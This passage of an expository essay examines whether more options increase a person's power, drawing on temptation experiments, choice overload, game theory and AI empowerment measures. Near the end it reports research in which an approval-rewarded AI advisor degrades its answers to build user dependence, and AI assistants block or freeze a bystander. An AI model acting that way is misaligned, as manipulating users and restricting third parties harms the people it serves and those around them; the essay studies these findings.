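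Before the task, participants ranked three arrangements: no access to the story, guaranteed access, and a free choice during the task. Toussaert then gave each participant the free choice with a probability of at least 1/2, regardless of their ranking. This let her observe people who had wanted a restriction but didn't get one.

| Ranking, from best to worst | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| No access, free choice, certain access | 35.8% |
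| Free choice above both others | 34.2% |
| No access tied with free choice, then certain access | 9.2% |
| No access, certain access, free choice | 6.7% |
| No access, then free choice tied with certain access | 2.5% |
| Any other | 11.7% |

The most common ranking was the one that set betweenness associates with resisting temptation with effort. Random ranking would have produced it only 7.7% of the time. Very few participants ranked the arrangements as someone certain to give in would. The fourth ranking violates set betweenness, and a person might hold it because they would feel guilty about choosing the story when they could have refused it.

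To rule out random temptation, Toussaert asked participants to predict what someone with the same ranking as theirs would do if free to choose, and paid $2 for a correct prediction. Almost everyone with the most common ranking predicted that such a person would resist. They were right, since only one of them read the story when free to do so, compared with over 20% of the other participants. People also did worse at the task when the story was available, which suggests that resisting took some effort.

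The preference for a restriction was often weak. Of the 43 people with the most common ranking, 25 would give up money or work longer to have no access instead of a free choice. Counting only people who would do so lowers the estimated share of such participants to about 23%. Toussaert also reports an earlier experiment by Augenblick and colleagues in which 59% of participants wanted a commitment when it was free and almost nobody wanted it when it cost $0.25. Strotz thought people bind themselves less often than one might expect because they are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities. A third of Toussaert's participants ranked the free choice first.

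*Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin, 2006) reports a field trial that found larger effects on behaviour. A bank in the Philippines offered 710 randomly chosen clients a savings account that blocked withdrawals until a date or savings target they had chosen. The account paid no more interest than an ordinary one, but 202 of them (28%) opened one. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among everyone who received the offer than in a control group.

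*Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason for caution about such demand. The researchers offered 1,248 gym members contracts that penalised them for missing an attendance target and paid them nothing for meeting it. Many accepted, and they exercised more as a result. But about half of those who accepted a contract to visit the gym more often also accepted one to visit less often. Hardly anyone could need protection from both temptations, so some of the demand probably came from people who misjudged the contracts or chose carelessly. Demand also fell when participants were given information that made them more aware of their self-control problems, although a genuine wish for commitment should have made it rise. Accepting a restriction is therefore weak evidence of temptation without further support, such as Toussaert's data on predictions and later choices.

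### Less welfare or less power?

If the person at lunch always resists, the burger lowers their welfare, but they can still do everything they could before, including eat the salad. The same is true of a former smoker who finds it unpleasant to be near cigarettes but never lights one. Toussaert points out that a smoking ban could benefit such people without changing what they do. On this reading, temptation violates the inclusion axiom as a condition on welfare but not as a condition on power.

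One could object that the person has lost the chance to eat salad in peace. If we count "salad in peace" and "salad after a struggle" as different futures, the larger menu no longer contains the smaller one, and the axiom doesn't rank them. Gul and Pesendorfer use a similar description when they rank pairs of a menu and the item chosen from it. But if every option includes the menu it came from, no menu contains another, and the axiom becomes as empty as it was for full visit distributions. It is more useful to describe the future as eating the salad and to treat the struggle as something that reduces the person's welfare.

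The case is different if the person always gives in. Strotz wrote that the prospect of disobeying one's own plan is a further constraint on which plans are attainable. In the morning, someone who will find the burger irresistible can bring about only a burger lunch by choosing the restaurant that serves both, and only a salad lunch by choosing the other. Neither set of attainable futures contains the other, so the axiom again doesn't apply. A measure that takes the best item on the printed menu would still score the larger menu at least as high, and would count an ability the person doesn't have.

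Heitzig and Potham's measure can account for temptation because it depends on how people actually behave. Suppose the possible goals are to have salad and to have a burger. Someone who can stick to either goal scores 1 bit at the restaurant with both dishes. Someone who always gives in to the burger scores 0 bits there, the same as at the restaurant with only salad. Someone who manages to eat the salad one time in three when that is their goal scores log₂(1/9 + 1), or about 0.15 bits, if ζ = 2, the value Heitzig and Potham prefer.

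The results from the laboratory and the bank support different interpretations. Almost everyone in the laboratory who wanted the restriction also resisted without it, so access to the story made them somewhat less comfortable but barely reduced what they were able to do. In the Philippines, people offered the restricted account saved more. If they had already been able to resist spending the money, the restriction should have made their lives easier without changing how much they saved. The account may have worked partly as a reminder, but the result suggests that being able to withdraw money at any time had kept some clients from carrying out their plans.

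Economists also disagree about whose power and welfare we should consider. Strotz described a person over time as many individuals with conflicting wishes, and concluded that respecting the consumer's choice has no clear meaning here. Removing the burger helps the morning self and frustrates the lunchtime self. Gul and Pesendorfer reply that in their model the person's preferences never change, so removing an unwanted temptation makes the person unambiguously better off. We can define a power score without choosing between these views if we specify the time at which it applies. For example, the person can get either dish at lunchtime, but in the morning they may be able to guarantee only one.

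Being able to commit is itself a form of power. Suppose both restaurants are open, and the person always gives in at lunchtime but can think calmly in the morning:

| Restaurants open | Lunches the person can bring about from the morning |
|---|---|
| Salad only | Salad |
| Salad and burgers | Burger |
| Both restaurants | Salad or burger |

Opening the second restaurant adds an attainable lunch and removes none, whichever restaurant opened first. When only one restaurant is open, adding a burger to its menu replaces one attainable lunch with another. A tempting option therefore reduces what this person can do only if they have no way to refuse it in advance. If the craving starts in the morning, keeping the salad restaurant open won't help, because the person will walk past it.

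## Do more options help someone who chooses imperfectly?

A craving pushes a person towards one particular option, but ordinary mistakes are less systematic. A diner in a hurry may point to the wrong line of the menu, and a longer menu has more wrong lines. Measures based on the best option for each goal leave out such mistakes. Including them requires a choice rule, which gives the probability that the agent takes each option on a menu.

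### Two scores for the same choices

The Boltzmann-rational leader in an earlier section followed the softmax rule, which gives an option worth u a probability proportional to e^(βu), where β is the agent's precision. With β = 0 the agent picks uniformly at random, and with a very high β it almost always picks the best option.

Suppose β is 1 and the options are worth 1 and 0. The agent takes the better one with probability e/(e + 1), so it gets 0.73 on average. Adding a second option worth 0 lowers the average to e/(e + 2), or 0.58. But another common score, the logarithm of the summed exponentials, rises from ln(e + 1) = 1.31 to ln(e + 2) = 1.55.

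The first score measures attainment, because it is what the agent actually gets on average. When β is 1, the second equals the first plus the entropy of the agent's choice, here in natural units:

| Values of the options | Average value | Entropy of the choice | Log of summed exponentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0.731 | 0.582 | 1.313 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.576 | 0.975 | 1.551 |

The new option makes the agent less successful and less predictable, and the extra unpredictability raises the log-sum. The log-sum rises whenever an option is added, even an exact copy of an existing one.

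The log-sum does measure attainment if the agent makes no mistakes and its tastes vary. Suppose each option's value gets a random bonus, drawn independently from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-shaped curve with a long upper tail). An agent that always takes the best option then chooses with the softmax probabilities, and its expected value is the log-sum plus a constant. This is the expected value of the best option, as in Kreps's theory, so it satisfies the inclusion axiom. We therefore can't tell which score to use just from how often someone takes each option. We also need to know whether the person who took the option worth 0 wanted it at the time.

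If the choices are mistakes, an added option lowers the average if and only if it is worth less than the current average. An option worth 0.9 would raise the average from 0.73 to 0.80. Like the averages in an earlier section, this one is over options, but softmax gives better options more weight.

### Power for an agent that can't find the best action

Under POWER, you have the ability to win the lottery, because nothing stops you from buying the winning ticket. Turner and colleagues concede that this seems wrong, so they define a suboptimal version of POWER. It uses a function called pol, which takes a reward function and returns the best policy that the agent knows for it. Suboptimal POWER is the average reward that these policies earn, rescaled as before, and it equals ordinary POWER if pol always returns an optimal policy.

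The example has 10 to the power of 10¹⁰ actions at every state. At the starting state, half of them lead to a left-hand state and half to a right-hand state. On the left, half lead to one terminal state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third terminal state, one leads to a fourth, and all the rest lead to a fifth. An agent that learns by trying actions at random will soon learn how to reach the other states, but it will almost certainly never find the two actions that lead to the third and fourth terminal states.

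With independent uniform rewards, and an agent that cares only about where it ends up, suboptimal POWER is:

| What the agent knows | At the start | On the left | On the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Everything except the two rare actions | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Everything | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

The right-hand state has more futures, but it gives less power to an agent that can't find two of them. The first column also shows that an agent can gain power by learning, without moving or changing its surroundings.

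An agent that chooses badly may still tend to end up where more outcomes are available. Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, describe a game in which Pac-Man can die, reach a cherry or reach an apple. A player that picks one of the three at random survives two times in three but gets its favourite outcome only one time in three, so its tendency to end up in the larger set isn't evidence that it can use that set.

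### A measure built on how people behave

Turner and colleagues leave pol open, so anyone applying it has to specify what the agent knows and how it errs. Heitzig and Potham do this by modeling how a person would act if they had a given goal. They suggest a mixture of habit and softmax choice, both reflecting social norms. The person may be wrong about what others will do, and the precision of their choices may vary with the situation. The AI system that uses the measure does not infer which goal the person actually has.

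The person's capability for a goal is 1 once they have attained it. Until then, it is the expected capability at the next state, multiplied by a discount factor. It is 0 if they reach a terminal state without attaining the goal. Capability is therefore the discounted probability that this person, acting as the model predicts, will attain the goal.

Heitzig and Potham derive part of this formula from axioms. The axioms require capability to depend only on how probable each course of events is. It must be zero exactly when the person has no chance of attaining the goal, and below 1 until they attain it. Before then, it must depend only on the capabilities at the possible next states, and must rise when those rise. Even with an added independence axiom like the one in expected-utility theory, these conditions allow many formulas. Heitzig and Potham choose the simplest and call the choice pragmatic.

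They then combine the capabilities with the formula from the bound on empowerment, now for any set of goals:

power = log₂ of the sum over goals of capability^ζ.

The conditions described in earlier sections require a sum in which each goal's contribution rises faster and faster with capability. Under a further axiom, reducing every capability by the same factor, as a delay does, must not change which of two situations ranks higher. Each contribution must therefore be capability raised to an exponent ζ greater than 1. The logarithm comes from an axiom that power from unrelated choices adds. Someone who can have any of four dishes and, separately, either of two drinks should have 2 + 1 = 3 bits of power. The sums for the two choices multiply, so taking the logarithm makes the bits add.

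Heitzig and Potham argue for ζ = 2 by symmetry. A person who can secure any of k outcomes scores log₂ k bits. If the k outcomes are instead equally likely whatever the person does, chance alone determines the result, and they think the score should be equally far below zero, at −log₂ k. The formula gives (1 − ζ) log₂ k here, which equals −log₂ k only when ζ = 2.

### How many options to offer

Suppose a person has k actions, each of which attains a different goal. Given a goal, the intended action is worth 1 to them and the others are worth 0, and they choose by softmax with precision 2. They pick the intended action with probability e²/(e² + k − 1). With ζ = 2 and no discounting, their power is:

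| Actions | Chance of the intended one | Power (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.634 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 1.017 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 1.094 |
| 7 | 0.55 | 1.092 |
| 12 | 0.40 | 0.954 |
| 24 | 0.24 | 0.505 |
| 41 | 0.16 | −0.005 |

Power peaks at six actions, and with 41 or more the person scores lower than someone who has no choice. Heitzig and Potham show that power is highest when k is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), which is 6.4 here. An AI system that follows their measure would therefore avoid overwhelming people with options, whereas one that maximised ordinary empowerment would offer as many as it could.

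The peak depends on the preference for reliability as well as on the mistakes. If ζ were 1, power would keep rising towards log₂ e², or 2.89 bits, as the menu grew. A shopper whose favourite jam is equally likely to be any of 24 does better at a shop that stocks all 24 than at one that stocks six. The smaller shop has the favourite a quarter of the time, and the shopper then picks it 60% of the time, so they get it on 15% of visits. The larger shop always has it, and they get it on 24% of visits. The measure still gives the smaller shop more than twice as many bits. A shopper whose favourite is among the six does better at the smaller shop, where they get it on 60% of visits rather than 24%.

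The result also depends on how the error rate changes as actions are added. Heitzig and Potham sometimes use a model in which people err at a fixed rate. If the person picked the intended action 60% of the time however many actions were available, every added action would increase their power, and 24 actions would give them 3.11 bits. With ζ = 2, quadrupling the number of available goals increases power unless it cuts the success rate by half or more.

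The layout of the menu can matter more than its length. A single list of 36 items gives the softmax chooser only 0.13 bits. If we instead sort the items into six groups of six, and the person finds the right group as reliably as the right item within it, they succeed 36% of the time and have 2.19 bits, before any reduction for the extra step.

Some options help only people who make mistakes. In another of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person orders a robot to do A or B and errs 10% of the time. The robot can obey at once or first ask for confirmation, which lets the person cancel and start again. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, asking once raises the person's capability for each goal from 0.89 to 0.96, and their power from 0.67 bits to 0.89 bits. Asking twice gives slightly less power than asking once, 0.88 bits, because the person may fail to confirm a correct order. Someone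 who never erred would only lose time by being asked.

### The evidence on choice overload

The best-known evidence comes from *When Choice Is Demotivating* (2000), by the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper. They set up a tasting table in a Californian grocery store, offered either 6 or 24 jams, and gave a discount coupon to everyone who stopped. The large display attracted more people, but only 3% bought jam, compared with 30% at the small display, according to Alfred's *Paradox of choice*, an online summary. In another of their experiments, people chose a chocolate from 6 or 30. Those with 30 enjoyed the choice more, but found it harder and were less satisfied with their pick. Only 12% of them took chocolates instead of money as payment, compared with 48% of those with 6.

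Later studies often failed to find the effect. *Can there ever be too many options?* (Scheibehenne, Todd and Greifeneder, 2010) combined data from 63 experimental conditions and 5,036 participants. The average effect of a larger assortment was virtually zero, but results varied considerably between studies, and no set of conditions reliably produced overload. According to Science 2.0's *Too many choices not so fast psychologists say*, the analysis also found that more options tended to help people who already had clear preferences. That fits the softmax model, in which raising precision from 2 to 4 would move the peak from 6 options to about 54.

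Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman were less sceptical in their meta-analysis, *Choice Overload* (2015). They found that overload was more likely when the options were complex, the task was difficult, people were unsure what they wanted, or people wanted to decide with little effort. After allowing for these factors, they found a significant overall effect. The two analyses are compatible if large assortments help some people and hinder others, since these opposite effects can average out to near zero.

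None of these results directly measures how often people attain their goals. A shopper who leaves without jam may not have wanted any, and dissatisfaction lowers welfare but can occur even when someone has picked their favourite. A direct test would give people a goal and record how often they attain it from the small menu and from the large one.

The jam result also doesn't look like softmax error. *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload* (Caliari and Petri, 2025) studies a condition called regularity, under which adding an option never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen. Softmax satisfies it, because the new option takes probability from all the old ones. But shoppers could leave without jam at both displays, and the share who did rose from 70% to 97% with the larger display. Part of the rise may have come from the larger display attracting people who may have stopped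 only to look.

Caliari and Petri count something as overload only if it violates regularity and makes the chooser worse off. In their main model, a person first shortlists every option that seems close enough to the best, then picks from the shortlist with probabilities that favour better options. Suppose two options are worth 10 and 8. When these are the only options, the person can tell them apart, so they shortlist only the first and get 10. Now add an option worth 5. The person can still rule it out, but the longer menu makes the other two harder to tell apart, so both make the shortlist. If the person picks between them with probabilities proportional to their worth, they take the second 44% of the time and get 9.1 on average, even though they never choose the new option.

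Another possible cause is limited attention, where people overlook options on a long menu. Caliari and Petri prove that the two explanations are mutually exclusive and give conditions for telling them apart. The difference matters for power because someone who can't distinguish the best option from those closest to it still has a chance of picking it, but someone who overlooks the best option can't pick it.

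### The cost of thinking and the cost of being second-guessed

A person can also avoid mistakes by thinking harder, but thinking takes effort. Haluk Ergin and Todd Sarver's *A Unique Costly Contemplation Representation* (2010) models a person who is unsure of their own tastes and chooses how much to think before picking from a menu. The value of the menu is the expected value of the best choice given what the thinking reveals, minus the disutility of the thinking, when the person chooses the optimal amount of thinking.

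Suppose a diner would get 10 from one of two dishes and 0 from the other, but doesn't know which is which. Either dish alone is worth 5 on average. If finding out takes 3 off the payoff, the menu with both is worth 7. If it takes off 8, the diner picks without thinking and gets 5 on average, the same as from either dish alone. The effort of thinking therefore doesn't violate the weak axiom in this model, because the diner is free to think only as much as they would have about the smaller menu and choose the same dish. Unavoidable effort can violate the axiom. If the diner has to read every line before ordering, and each line takes 0.5 off the payoff, each useless dish makes the menu worse.

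Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Scrutiny and Conservatism*, describe a cost that arises after the choice. A physician picks a treatment using an uncertain test and expects to be judged later, when everyone knows which treatment would have been best. The value of a set of treatments is the expected outcome minus K times the expected shortfall from the best choice in hindsight. In their example, two types of patient are equally common, and the test identifies the type correctly 60% of the time:

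| Treatment | Outcome for type 1 | Outcome for type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Established | 10 | 1 |
| Standard | 5 | 6 |
| Experimental | 14 | −2.5 |

Adding the experimental treatment to the other two raises the expected outcome from 6 to 6.5. But it also raises the expected shortfall from 2 to 3.5, because the best choice in hindsight is now much better for type 1. If K is more than 1/3, the physician would rather not have the experimental treatment available. The physician still chooses the best treatment for the patient given the test, so patients do better when the experimental treatment is available, even if the physician would prefer that it weren't.

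Cheung and Wang's main axiom requires that adding an option not make the list worse if the option is never better in hindsight than the best of the old ones. For example, a treatment worth 8 for type 1 and 5 for type 2 is never the best in hindsight, but it is a good compromise when the physician is unsure. Adding it would also raise the expected outcome to 6.5, so it would raise the value of the list for any K.

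### When is ignoring an option an ability?

Defenders of the inclusion axiom can reply that nobody has to consider the extra jams. An agent can ignore an added option if, for every goal, it can still act exactly as it would have without the option. If it ignores the option whenever that is better, the addition can't lower its attainment, so even a measure based on its actual choices will satisfy the weak axiom. Ergin and Sarver's diner can ignore added options in this way. The softmax chooser can't ignore the third option, because the softmax rule gives every option on the menu some probability.

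Whether an agent has the ability can depend on what it already knows. Suppose the right-hand state in Turner and colleagues' example starts with only three actions, one for each terminal state. An agent that tries actions at random will soon find all three, and its suboptimal POWER there will be 3/4. If someone then adds a million more actions that all lead to the fifth state, the agent can keep using the three it knows and loses nothing. An agent that arrives after the change and tries 100 actions at random has about a 0.01% chance of finding any particular one of the rare actions, so its suboptimal POWER will probably be 1/2. The added actions create no new futures, so the weak axiom requires the two versions of the state to score the same.

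Similarly, a shopper who bought from the six-jam shelf last week can look for the same label among 24 jars, but a newcomer can't tell which 18 were added. The newcomer could consider only six jars picked at random, but would usually leave out the jam they wanted. A shopping list or a search box would let them ignore the other jams without knowing which were new.

If someone can attain every old goal just as reliably from the larger menu, the reply succeeds. But if their success rate for a goal falls from 73% to 58%, they have lost a future they could bring about before, namely a 73% chance of attaining that goal. The axiom then doesn't apply, as with the irresistible burger.

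## What if other people react to the added option?

Someone who can ignore an added option can't make other people ignore it. A borrower may intend to repay and still find that nobody will lend once the law lets borrowers walk away from their debts. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling noted that legal textbooks list being sued among the rights of a corporation. This right is useful to a company because others won't rely on its promises if nobody can sue it.

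### Fixed behaviour, guarantees and equilibrium

Whether such cases violate the inclusion axiom depends on how a measure models other people. Suppose a lender is deciding whether to make a loan. Without the loan, each party gets 1. If the lender makes the loan and the borrower repays it, the borrower gets 3 and the lender gets 2. If the borrower defaults, the borrower gets 5 and the lender gets 0. At first the courts enforce repayment. Then the law changes, and the borrower can also default.

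Let u(a, b) be an agent's payoff when it does a and the others follow behaviour b. The simplest model holds b fixed and scores a set of options A by

max over a in A of u(a, b).

Adding options to A means the maximum is over a larger set, so the score can't fall. This assumes that other people may respond to what the agent does, as a chess player responds to moves, but not to what the agent could have done instead.

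A second model scores what the agent can guarantee against any behaviour in some set B:

max over a in A of [ min over b in B of u(a, b) ].

Each old option keeps its minimum, so the maximum again can't fall. This holds even if the others resent the new option, because the minimum already covers the worst they could do. But B has to stay the same, because the guarantee can fall if the others gain options too.

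In a third model, the others do what is best for themselves and expect the agent to do the same, as in a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing only their own behaviour. This means b can change when A does, so neither proof works.

| Model of the lender | Borrower must repay | Borrower can also default |
|---|---|---|
| Always lends | 3 | 5 |
| Does whatever is worst for the borrower | 1 | 1 |
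| Does what is best for itself | 3 | 1 |

The new option lowers the borrower's score only in the last row, where the lender foresees a default and refuses the loan. The first two results hold for each possible goal, so they also hold for measures such as POWER that average over goals.

### When everybody gains an option

The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known game in which extra options seem to do harm. Two players who can only cooperate get 3 each. Suppose both become able to defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0, and if both defect they get 1 each. Defecting gives a player more whatever the other does, so both defect and each gets 1 instead of 3.

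This example is weaker evidence against the axiom than the loan, because two people's options grew at once. Your own equilibrium payoff in each of the four possible cases is:

| | Other player can only cooperate | Other player can also defect |
|---|---|---|
| You can only cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| You can also defect | 5 | 1 |

Being able to defect raises your payoff whatever the other player does, and you end up worse off only because the other player can defect too. The axiom concerns the effect of an agent's own options, so the dilemma violates it only if we score the pair as a group, whose total payoff falls from 6 to 2. Even then, a pair that could sign a binding agreement would lose nothing, since it could still agree to cooperate.

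The mathematician Dietrich Braess described a similar effect on roads in 1968. In a common textbook version, 4,000 drivers travel from a start to a finish by one of two routes. The first route has a narrow road, which takes T/100 minutes when T drivers use it, followed by a wide road that always takes 45 minutes. The second has a wide road followed by a narrow one. The drivers split evenly, and each trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

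A builder then adds a link that takes no time to travel, from the end of the first narrow road to the start of the second. All 4,000 drivers now take both narrow roads. Each narrow road takes 40 minutes, so the trip takes 80. Nobody can save time by going back to an old route, which would take 40 + 45 = 85 minutes.

With the link added, every driver has an extra route but arrives 15 minutes later. But again, each driver's own access to the link helps that driver. If only one driver could use it, that driver's trip would take about 40 minutes instead of 65. Once everyone else uses it, a driver without access would need 85 minutes instead of 80.

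### Throwing an option away

Schelling was more interested in people who give up options deliberately. In an example adapted from his, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer and $15,000 to its owner, so they could agree on any price in between. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At any higher price the house would cost him more than $21,000 in total, so he would refuse. If the owner knows this, the best she can do is accept $16,000. Without the bet, they might have split the difference at $17,500.

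The bet has to be visible and hard to undo. If the owner never hears of it and holds out for $17,500, the buyer loses the house. If she has already made a similar bet that she won't sell for less than $19,000, there is no sale.

The bet took away the buyer's ability to pay $17,500 without a penalty, and he did better as a result. Giving that ability back would raise the likely price, which violates the weak axiom if we score the buyer by what he will get. Before the bet, though, he also had the option of making it, and he used that option to his advantage. As with the tempted diner who picks a restaurant in the morning, the score depends on when we take it.

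### Losing the default

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin argued in "Is More Choice Better Than Less?" (1982) that choices bring responsibility. People can't blame us for what we had no power to change, but once we have a choice, they can ask us to account for it and may press us to choose as they would like. A prenatal test, for example, gives parents a choice but exposes those who decline it to criticism that parents didn't face before the test existed.

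David Velleman developed this idea in "Against the Right to Die" (1992). If I invite you to dinner, you can come or decline, but you can no longer be absent because nobody asked you. Velleman applied this to euthanasia. An established right to die turns a patient's continued life from a default into a choice, and other people may expect reasons for that choice, especially if care is expensive or tiring to provide. Velleman accepted that hastening death can sometimes be justified, but he worried about patients for whom living by default would have been best. Once they have the right, they might reasonably choose death because they find it too hard to justify staying alive.

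Suppose an undisturbed evening at home is worth 5 to you, the dinner 3, and an evening at home after declining the invitation 2. Once invited, you are right to accept, but you would have been better off if you had never been invited. So someone taking up a new option doesn't prove that they benefited from having it.

### Did the options really grow?

A defender of the axiom can reply that the borrower's set of options never grew. Before the law changed, the borrower could bring about a future with a loan and a repayment. Afterwards, given how the lender reacts, no available future includes a loan. Neither set of futures contains the other, so the axiom doesn't rank them. The case resembles the library door that let in a draught and jammed the street door, except that here a person's decision closes off the old future. The change did expand the list of things the law allows the borrower to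 do, and a measure that scores this list will show a gain that the borrower doesn't have.

This reply works because we can describe what the borrower lost, a repaid loan, without mentioning the borrower's other options. It also works in Velleman's cases if your host takes offence or relatives start to ask a patient for reasons, because anyone could observe those changes to the old future. The case is harder if nothing changes except that you now stay at home by choice. You have then lost an evening at home without an invitation, which no set of options that includes the invitation could contain. If we count that evening as a separate future, the axiom has nothing left to rank, which was also the trouble with "salad in peace". It seems better to say that you can do as much as before but enjoy it less.

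The reply requires us to predict how people will react before we can tell whether one set of futures contains another, and those predictions may be harder to agree on than the axiom itself.

Scoring power by what a person can guarantee avoids this difficulty. The most you could guarantee was already 3 before the invitation, because the host could have invited you at any time, and it is still 3 afterwards. However, this score can be too pessimistic to be useful. A pedestrian can guarantee very little in a city where any driver could run them over. In the loan example, the guarantee is 1 whether or not the borrower can credibly promise to repay, even though that promise is what gets the borrower the loan.

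### What can someone who takes advice guarantee?

An AI system that can only give advice looks like a pure addition to a person's options, since the person is free to ignore it. Oberman tests this argument with a guarantee. As before, ε is the fraction of the time that the person follows the advice. For a utility function u and a state x, their guaranteed value is

W(x, ε; u) = max over the person's policies of [ min over the advisor's policies of V ],

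where V is the expected discounted utility and ε stays fixed. Oberman connects the minimum to the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that people are unfree if someone else could interfere with them at will, even if nobody does.

As stated earlier, W never rises as ε grows. This is because an advisor whose advice is followed more often can copy one whose advice is followed less often. For example, if one person follows advice 20% of the time and another follows it 50% of the time, the second person's advisor can send the first advisor's messages 40% of the time and otherwise recommend what the person would have done anyway. The first advisor's messages then determine 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of the second person's behaviour, and the person's own plan determines the other 80%. An advisor can therefore do at least as much harm at 50% as at 20%.

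The proof needs an advisor that can recommend any action the person could take, with the same results. Oberman calls this condition Echo and considers it realistic for a language model, which can produce any text of bounded length. Without Echo, the guarantee can rise. If the best route a driver knows is worth 0.5 per trip, and the advisor can only recommend a route worth 0.9, the guarantee per trip is 0.5 + 0.4ε. The condition also matters for the advisor's power, because an advisor that wants the person to do A but can only say "do B" does worse when it is obeyed more often.

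In Oberman's smallest example, a person chooses in each round between a hard task worth 1 and an easy one worth 0. Without an advisor, the person would always choose the hard task. When an advisor can recommend either task, the most the person can guarantee per round is 1 − ε. This is still true if the advisor always recommends the hard task and the person gets 1 every time, because the person couldn't prevent a loss of ε if the advice changed.

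For utilities between 0 and 1, the total loss of guaranteed value is at most ε/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, that is 5 out of a possible 10, so a small influence at each step might add up to a large loss over time. ε can also grow. In Oberman's model of how reliance grows, an advisor rewarded for users' approval may earn more total reward by giving slightly less helpful answers that build dependence. With one set of numbers, and reliance reset to zero after each session, this never increases the advisor's total reward in sessions of 15 rounds but does in sessions of 16.

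The result assumes that when people act on their own plans, they ignore any information in the advice. But a driver told to turn left might infer that there is traffic ahead and pick a third route. Someone who uses advice this way can guarantee at least as much as someone who doesn't. Oberman leaves open whether their guarantee also falls steadily as ε grows.

All of this is consistent with the proof that a guarantee satisfies the weak axiom. If ε and the effects of the messages stay the same, giving the person a new action can't lower W. The guarantee falls with ε because the advisor has more influence over what happens.

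### POWER with several players

Turner at first thought that power among several agents might mean being able to enforce one's will despite everyone else's best efforts, which is the guarantee again. He and Jacob Stavrianos chose a different definition in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (2021). They fix a strategy for every player and define a player's POWER as the reward from the best reply to the others' strategies, averaged over the player's possible goals. This is the fixed-behaviour model, so an added option can't lower the score. Heitzig and Potham's model also doesn't have people choose a best response to a robot's policy, though they may adapt to what the robot has already done.

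Stavrianos proves that in a constant-sum game, where the players' rewards always add up to the same total, the players' POWER adds up to at least that total, and equals it only in a Nash equilibrium. Suppose two players each show heads or tails. The first wins 1 if the coins match, and the second wins 1 if they differ. If both always show heads, each has a reply that is certain to win, so each has a POWER of 1 and the sum is 2. If both choose heads or tails with equal probability, neither can win more than half the time, and the sum is 1. As players get better, they make fewer mistakes for each other to exploit, so the sum of their POWER falls.

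*Game-theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, a follow-up, treats constant-sum games and games in which everyone receives the same payoff as opposite extremes. In the second kind, the combination of actions with the highest payoff is always an equilibrium, and added options can't lower that payoff. More options therefore don't make players worse off if they can coordinate on the best equilibrium.

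Fixing the other players' strategies leaves out Schelling's point that losing an option can help a player. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. A driver who visibly tears off the steering wheel forces the other to give way. But if the other driver's strategy is fixed, losing the wheel cannot raise POWER. Turner acknowledges in a comment that the definition doesn't cover this advantage. Another commenter objects that the definition requires us to work out what the other players will do. Whether the axiom holds depends on what we assume about them. When default becomes possible, the borrower's POWER rises from 3 to 5 if we keep the lender's old strategy, but falls from 3 to 1 if we use the equilibrium of each game.

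One can also measure the power that others have over an agent. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, define it as how much another player could reduce the agent's expected return by acting against it for a single step. In one of their games, action X earns 3, or 0 if the other player attacks, while action Y always earns 2. The other player therefore has a power of 3 over an agent that plays X and none over an agent that plays Y.

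An agent that starts with only X and gains Y can guarantee a payoff of 2 instead of 0. But if the other player never attacks, the best available payoff remains 3, so a measure that holds the other player's behaviour fixed does not rise when the safer action, Y, is added. Li and Dennis train agents to subtract a multiple λ of the other players' power from their reward. In this game, such an agent prefers Y when λ is above 1/3.

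### When one agent's options crowd out another's

The added option may also belong to someone else. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, study an AI assistant that helps a user while a bystander shares the same space. They measure the bystander's effective empowerment, which is the information that the bystander's next three actions carry about the resulting state. They say that the trained assistant disempowers the bystander if the bystander's total effective empowerment over an episode is lower with that assistant than with one that acts at random.

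They generated small grid worlds with walls and movable boxes, 100 for each type of assistant. They trained some assistants to increase the user's effective empowerment and others to help with the user's apparent goal. Neither kind of training took the bystander's empowerment into account. The table gives the share of grids in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

| What the assistant can do | Trained on the user's empowerment | Trained on the user's inferred goal |
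|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants stayed on the square that the bystander was trying to reach. The bystander could still attempt the same moves, so a count of its actions would have shown no loss, but those moves could no longer take it to the same places. When assistants could freeze the bystander, those trained on the user's inferred goal restricted it at a very high rate, perhaps because they treated its movements as interference. Assistants trained on the user's empowerment already expected the bystander to move at random, which may have given them less reason to stop it.

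The comparison with a random assistant affects these figures. In one grid, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the trained assistant left the box where it was. This counts as disempowerment because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box, even though the bystander would also have stayed trapped with no assistant. Yang and colleagues also keep the user's and the bystander's behaviour fixed, so the bystander never learns to avoid the assistant or bargain with the user.

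Yang and colleagues instead trained an assistant on the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Across 106 grids where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly. Yang and colleagues know of no objective way to decide how much weight each person should get.
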